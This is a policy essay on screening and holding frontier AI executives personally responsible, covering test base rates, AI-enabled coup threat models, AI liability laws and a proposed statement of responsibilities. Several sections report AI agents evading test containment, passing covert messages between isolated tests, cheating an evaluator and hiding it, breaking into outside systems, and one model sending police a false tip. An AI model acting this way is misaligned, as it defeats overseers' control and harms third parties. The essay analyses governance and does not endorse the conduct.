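In a later essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus treats fanatical ideology as a second danger in people who might control advanced AI. Fanaticism makes screening harder because a fanatic can be honest, modest and kind to colleagues. *What is malevolence?* adds that even people with dark traits can hold sincere moral convictions.

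Others have applied the idea to AI companies. *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), published by the Swiss business school IMD just after Altman's return to OpenAI, argues that overconfidence and narcissism can lead technology executives to take bold risks in pursuit of growth, and that this is dangerous when the product is AI.

### How many people a test would wrongly flag

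Suppose 2% of candidates have a dangerous trait, and a test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, 20 have the trait and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. The chance that a flagged candidate really has the trait is therefore

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16/114, or about 14%.

About six in seven flagged candidates are harmless, because the test wrongly flags some harmless people and they far outnumber the dangerous ones. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

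| Per 1,000 candidates | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Skilled faking halves the number caught | 8 | 12 | 98 | 8% |
| 4% of candidates have the trait | 32 | 8 | 96 | 25% |
| Flagged candidates take a second, equally good test | 13 | 7 | 10 | 57% |

The figures in the last row are correct only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A candidate who can charm one interviewer can probably charm another, so the real improvement would be smaller.

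The test is still somewhat useful under the original assumptions. A candidate who passes has about one chance in 220 of having the trait, compared with one in 50 before the test. An appointing body with many good candidates could reasonably respond to a flag by looking more closely, or even by choosing someone else. It could not fairly dismiss a sitting chief executive over a 14% chance of having the trait. Even for new appointments, wrongly rejecting a tenth of the harmless candidates would be a serious loss where experts are scarce, as they are in AI safety.

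### Whether the traits can be measured

Most personality tests rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and job applicants describe themselves generously. In 2006, Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined studies that compared job applicants with people who had nothing to gain. The applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, enough to make an average person look better than about two-thirds of the comparison group. Some applicants may really have been more conscientious, but all of them had a reason to exaggerate.

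Faking is probably a bigger problem for the traits that matter here, since deceiving people is part of Machiavellianism. Althaus and Baumann point out that researchers have mostly studied people whose crimes or personal problems brought them to a psychologist's attention. A cruel but self-controlled person, who seldom gets caught, may be much more dangerous and score quite differently on a test. Brain scans might eventually be harder to fake, but no existing scan reliably identifies such people.

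The best-known figure for executives comes from Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, who in 2010 assessed 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management training. About 4% met a common threshold for psychopathy, far more than in the general population. Colleagues thought the high scorers were good communicators but poor managers. The sample was small and the companies had chosen it, so the figure may not hold for executives in general. A 2019 review of 92 samples by Karen Landay and colleagues found only a very weak tendency for people with psychopathic traits to become leaders, and an even weaker tendency for them to be worse at leading.

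Screeners learn more by asking people who know a candidate than by asking the candidate. Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones found in 2010 that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance considerably better than the person's own ratings did. They studied ordinary traits such as conscientiousness, so the method is less certain to expose a skilled manipulator. The candidate may have charmed, bribed or frightened friends and colleagues, who at an AI company may also own shares that would fall if the chief executive left. The best witnesses would be former colleagues with no remaining stake, interviewed in confidence by someone the candidate did not choose. An interviewer could ask them what the candidate did after losing an argument, or whether the candidate had punished anyone for bringing bad news, and compare their answers.

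### Seizing power without other people's help

Dangerous leaders have always needed helpers. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, they failed partly because their own officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An executive could secretly train a company's models to serve her, and those models could build the same loyalty into their successors. A small group could keep the most capable model for itself and use a vast number of copies to plan a takeover, hack its opponents' computers or design weapons.

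In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back by threatening in a letter to quit, because the company could not run without them. If AI systems could do most of their work, a leader could ignore such a letter. Likewise, an automated launch system would have no officer like Major Harold Hering, who asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The system would carry out every valid order unless somebody deliberately designed it to refuse some.

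Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and that independent experts search the models and their training data for hidden loyalties. A company's security would have to prevent even its own senior executives from getting a version without safeguards. Companies would share their most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough of it to carry out a coup.

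These rules restrain individuals without anyone having to judge their character. Their weak point is enforcement, because executives hire and can dismiss the security staff who are supposed to restrain them. Nobody else at SpaceX can remove Elon Musk, so he could overrule almost anyone there who tried to restrain him. Outside inspectors would therefore have to check the company's access controls.

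### Stigma and abuse

Rivals could also use a personality test against a leader. In the Soviet Union, psychiatrists declared dissidents mentally ill so that the state could lock them up without a trial. General Petro Grigorenko spent years in psychiatric hospitals for criticising the government, and American psychiatrists who examined him in 1979 found no mental illness. Officials who could reject an AI company's leaders would be tempted to misuse personality tests in a similar way, and a psychological label is harder to disprove than an accusation of a crime.

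Psychiatric diagnosis can be abused in democracies too. During the 1964 American presidential campaign, a magazine reported that 1,189 psychiatrists thought the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically unfit for office. None of them had examined him for the survey. He sued the magazine and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they had not examined. The same caution should apply to articles that diagnose AI executives from interviews and social media posts.

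Stigma is another problem, because people who fear a label will hide what they ought to discuss. A missile officer who could lose his post for seeing a psychologist has a reason to avoid one. The nuclear program partly addresses this by letting medical staff recommend a temporary suspension without revealing every private detail. American law also limits what employers can ask. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a company had broken disability law by using a test designed to detect mental illness when deciding promotions.

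These dangers would be smaller if examiners were independent of both the government and the company, and if the appointing body used the results only to decide whether to appoint someone, never to remove them. The body could also rely mainly on documented conduct, such as lying to a board or retaliating against a critic, because a candidate can dispute such claims with evidence. This would leave little of the personality test, but that may be acceptable, because the purpose of screening is to protect the public from harmful conduct.

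### Dividing the power instead

Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, objects to the search for trustworthy leaders. She argues that nobody bases food safety on a chief executive's feelings about salmonella, and that a responsible executive can always leave or change their mind. Althaus and Baumann largely agree with her, writing that checks and balances may already be among the best protections against malevolent leaders.

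Requiring a majority vote of a committee can reduce the risk more than screening a single decision-maker. If 2% of candidates have a dangerous trait and one person decides on releases, the chance that this person has it is one in 50, or about one in 220 after the screening test. If a release needs a majority of a seven-member committee, the chance that four or more members have the trait is about one in 190,000, even without screening.

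That figure assumes that the members are chosen independently. A chief executive who picks the committee can fill it with admirers, and a skilled manipulator needs to persuade only three decent colleagues. Dividing control among more people also increases the risk when any one of them can do the damage alone. The chance that at least one of the seven has the trait is about 13%, so giving each of them a copy of a model's weights would be much more dangerous than giving one person a copy. Nuclear crews avoid this problem by requiring two people to act together. An AI company could require the same when anyone, including the chief executive, copies a model's weights, changes its safeguards or uses a version without safeguards.

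## Laws and proposals for holding AI leaders personally responsible

Requiring two people to act together makes some bad decisions harder to make, but it doesn't determine who is held responsible when both approve one. Current AI law nearly always holds the company responsible. Shareholders then pay for any fine, while the person who made the decision may lose nothing.

### What current laws require of individuals

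California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from the developer. For a company worth $850 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is about a millionth of its value.

The statute does not require the company to name anyone responsible for the framework. However, a large developer must give employees who work on the most serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously. It must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not show a report to anyone accused in it. A director who has seen a report cannot easily claim ignorance later, but the statute sets no penalty for ignoring the report.

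New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act much closer to California's law. Its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply to the developer.

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Again the company pays. But the act's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, makes members of a signatory's top management responsible for the risks that their own parts of the business create. At least one other top manager must monitor those risks, and that person may not also run research or product development. A board committee or an independent body oversees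 all of these managers.

This is quite close to a British bank's statement of responsibilities, except that no regulator approves the people or can fine them for failing in the role. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these roles, and Meta refused to sign. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that tools a developer builds purely for its own use remain largely outside the act.

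The chief executive of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. This duty, which protects investors, applies to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, but not OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public. None of the AI laws requires a similar certification for safety frameworks.

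American food law goes much further. It can send a chief executive to prison over food safety, even though safety may not depend on the executive's character, as Freese argues. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had told subordinates to deal with the problem, but the court held that he was guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct it and had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless. He was fined only $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had found no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

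### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but it did not name any officers as defendants. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

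The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 violations against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, which could make the total far larger. Part of the money could come from the Foundation, which is a charity, and the executives who ran the tests would pay nothing.

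The court orders California seeks may matter more to individuals than the money, because an executive who knowingly disobeys an order against the company can personally be held in contempt of court. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

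Florida has sued Sam Altman by name, seeking to hold him personally liable for harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June before the break-in, alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The state had earlier widened its investigation of OpenAI to cover possible crimes (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

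An executive is not usually liable for everything a company does. Florida will probably have to use emails and testimony to show that Altman directed or took part in the conduct it complains of. A statement of responsibilities would have settled part of this in advance.

### The "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The commitment, which Trump called "morally binding", recommends internal controls during training, a team to stop models from breaking into other systems, and an outside auditor.

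In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin observes that the pact's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

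Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that an independent board-level committee is supposed to review reports on each company's controls. Görgen (2026) adds in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that Mark Zuckerberg explained this as meaning each company's own board, and that no public authority receives the reports. Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on Meta's board, and the board of SpaceX, which owns xAI, cannot dismiss Elon Musk. The auditors could still find real problems, but at both companies they would report to boards with little power over the man in charge.

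*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is more favourable, calling the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The commitment does give critics a public promise to quote, but the government soon wanted something firmer. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Trump's Super Intelligence Force then told companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

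### A brokerage regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. He based it on FINRA, a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States.

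FINRA regulates people as well as firms. Brokers must register and usually pass exams, and customers can look up their disciplinary records. Each firm must name a registered supervisor for every line of business, and its chief executive must certify every year that the firm has procedures for following the rules. FINRA can fine or suspend individuals, or bar them from working with any member firm. Nguyen and colleagues describe a body that would test models, but they don't mention a register of AI executives or a power to bar them.

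Adding a register would give the body a useful power over individuals. If a head of research hid a failed test from the body, it could bar her from such jobs at every member company. Without a register, she could resign and take the same job at a rival within a month. The ban would work only once membership was compulsory, because otherwise a company that wanted to hire her could leave the body.

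The body would also need a public agency to oversee it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI executive facing a bar would have a similar argument. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that companies would be paying the people who judge them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008. They would let the industry fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of standards. Decisions to bar people need to be at least as independent of the companies' money.

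OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Görgen, and plan to launch it by early 2027. Its tasks would include defining how companies report incidents.

### Evaluators, named owners and stop powers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. His November plan for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures apply to companies. Blocking a dangerous training run would do more good than fining somebody afterwards, but it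 would not by itself penalize an executive who had ignored warnings and pushed for the run.

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with the executive. Before each consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would later add the outcome. The records would also cover early choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. The public would see a summary with the name of the person who decided and whether that person had overridden a warning. The names of those who objected would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak up safely.

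Rosenbacke and colleagues think Amodei's evaluators lack three things that a bank supervisor has: pay that does not come from the supervised company, a set of increasingly strong measures, and the power to use the strongest. Their proposed outside supervisor would read the whole record and be financed by a fund to which all the companies contributed. It could stop a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment.

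They also want each company to publish, for every new generation of models, how long the model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. If building takes five months and checking takes seven, the company may be training the next model before anyone has finished examining the last. These times are only a warning, because the length of a check doesn't show how good it was. The company would therefore also publish in advance which checks it must finish before going further.

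A company could start publishing its decision records and clocks next week. The supervisor's power to order a stop needs to be written into a contract, and eventually into law, because a company facing an expensive stop could leave a voluntary scheme. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they have an interest in the idea because they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

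*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closer to the British banking regime. In it, a fictional developer files its safety framework with a federal regulator and names its chief safety officer as accountable for carrying it out. After government testers find that a model is better at hacking than the company thought, the head of a separate team of federal examiners based at the company writes to the chief safety officer, who has seven days to answer. The company stops using the model internally, as its own framework requires. Knowingly giving false figures in certain reports brings penalties. However, the chief safety officer is the only accountable officer the scenario names, so this accountability does not extend to a chief executive who sets an impossible schedule.

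Mehta borrows a different part of banking reform, the rule that riskier banks must hold more capital. Developers would estimate how much damage a model could do by multiplying its training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently it acts and one for how many systems and people it can reach. More dangerous models would need more testing and tighter controls. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.02 counts for 1.8% of its compute. If it escapes and its reach turns out to be 0.5, the figure should have been 45%, which is 25 times as much. To address this, Mehta sets a minimum reach score for very capable models. The result still depends heavily on somebody's judgement that the model cannot escape, and the company should name that person.

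### What OpenAI knew in May and in July

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between tests that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN-mandated scientific panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

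Employees had also warned management months before the break-in that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to New York Times reporting cited by Görgen.

In July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and Xinhua reports that they reached five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

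In May the company had an odd signal and a general warning, and by late July it had an explanation. The public evidence does not show that any one executive had both the signal and the warning in May. A good division of responsibilities would have made it somebody's job to connect them.

### A statement of responsibilities for a frontier developer

The table illustrates what a developer like OpenAI could file with a regulator. It does not describe how OpenAI divides the work.

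| Post | Answers for | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Release schedule, safety budget, and anything no one else owns | Final decision on training and release, with written reasons for overruling the people below |
| Head of research | What agents do in tests, and which tools and passwords they get | Change or cancel a test |
| Head of containment | Keeping tests cut off from the internet and from one another | Stop any test immediately |
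| Head of monitoring | Watching the agents, following up odd signals, and keeping logs the agents cannot alter | See all logs and take concerns to the board |
| Head of incident reporting | Telling victims, officials and directors what happened | Send a report without the chief executive's approval |
| Chair of the board's safety committee | Reading warnings and checking that the people above can use their powers | Hold a release |

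The head of containment would have been the first to answer for the break-in. It is less clear who was responsible in real life. Görgen reports that employees identified Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as responsible for day-to-day security decisions, but this account is secondhand, and he might well describe his role differently. If he or someone else had signed a statement like this one, there would be much less dispute about who was responsible.

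When containment fails, the person responsible for it should be found guilty only if a regulator shows that they did not take reasonable steps, as under the British banking rules. In May, reasonable steps would have included a rule that engineers report unexplained outgoing traffic the same day. The head of containment should then have cut the affected tests off from the internet, traced where the traffic went and looked for the same pattern in other tests. No one could have repaired an unknown software flaw, but a careful person would have assumed that such flaws existed and added a second barrier.

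Restarting the tests after wiping the message board is harder to defend, unless someone had good reason to think the agents could not build another. Staff deserve some protection from being judged in hindsight. Engineers at a large AI company may see dozens of oddities a week, nearly all harmless, and stopping for every one would halt research. An investigator should ask how the company treated similar signals at the time, and read what the person in charge wrote before the outcome was known.

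The sanction would depend on what the investigator found. None of the rows below is a finding about anyone at OpenAI.

| Finding | Who answers | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers told nobody about the traffic, despite clear rules and good training | The company | No personal sanction |
| The head of containment heard about it and let the tests run without checking | Head of containment | Fine and loss of delayed bonus |
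| The head of containment stopped the tests, and the chief executive restarted them to meet a release date without giving written reasons | Chief executive | Larger fine, loss of bonus, and a ban for some years |
| Someone knowingly gave officials a false account | That person | Long ban, and prosecution where the false statement is a crime |

Britain has sanctioned bankers for conduct like that in the second and fourth rows. British rules also forbid a financial firm to pay an individual's fine. An AI law would need the same rule, because a fine that shareholders pay would do little to deter an executive.

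A statement of responsibilities also needs to be backed by rules, because the British test starts with a breach by the company. Neither California nor New York has a detailed rule on how to contain AI agents during tests, but California already requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Its legislature could also require every promise in a framework to name the senior person responsible for it. If a company had promised to isolate its tests, investigators could then check its conduct against that promise and identify who was responsible for keeping it.

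The reporting duties also need improvement. Under California's act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the July break-in caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the agents' conduct met that test is open to dispute. The EU's code is clearer and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

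### Objections to personal responsibility

A statement of responsibilities mostly attaches names to work that somebody should already be doing. Six posts at each of twelve developers would make 72 people, far fewer than the British banking regime covers. Critics can still fairly say that there are too few qualified people and that the threat of a ban would frighten some away. The shortage is worse among the people who would check on those holding the posts. Americans for Responsible Innovation imagine a resident team of 10 to 12 federal examiners at each large developer, or up to 144 people for the same twelve companies. Nguyen and colleagues call people able to test frontier models the scarcest resource, and suggest stable careers outside the companies and scholarships in return for public service. Training them will take years, so a regulator would have to begin with the largest developers.

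A second danger is that blame will fall on subordinates. A chief executive could make a mid-level manager head of containment, ignore his requests and dismiss him after an accident, so the first table has a column for powers. A regulator could refuse any statement that makes people answer for things they cannot stop, and the duty to give written reasons would move responsibility to whoever overruled them. Park's conviction shows that a court can hold the head of a company responsible even after he has delegated the work. Engineers who noticed something odd and reported it should face no sanction, even if they misunderstood it.

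The objection about secrecy is more serious. An executive who reports a containment failure may be providing the evidence used to ban her, so she might not report it or might stop keeping records. Companies can be slow to disclose problems even without personal penalties, and such penalties could make them slower. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

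In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly spare executives who promptly report an honest mistake, and punish hiding a failure much more heavily than the failure itself. It could also treat a missing record as a breach in itself. Outsiders must still have a real chance of finding what a company hides or misses. For example, Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had entered US government websites without the company noticing.

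Too much personal risk can also make people timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest. A head of containment who feared for her career might forbid useful safety experiments because they involve dangerous models. Judging her on the care she took rather than the outcome reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

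Developers might also move abroad. The law can limit this by applying to any company that sells its models in a market, wherever the company is based. The EU's act already covers foreign developers that offer a model in Europe, and Hassabis's body would eventually control access to American customers. A company that left California would still need those customers, and many of its researchers might refuse to move. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could also make supervision a condition of doing business.

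This reply is weakest when a company trains and uses a model only in a country with no such rules. The model's agents could break into systems anywhere, as OpenAI's did from inside a test, and a ban on selling the model would do little to deter a developer that never planned to sell it. Governments would need to agree to investigate such cases together and enforce one another's bans. Until they do, an executive banned in one country could take a similar job in another.
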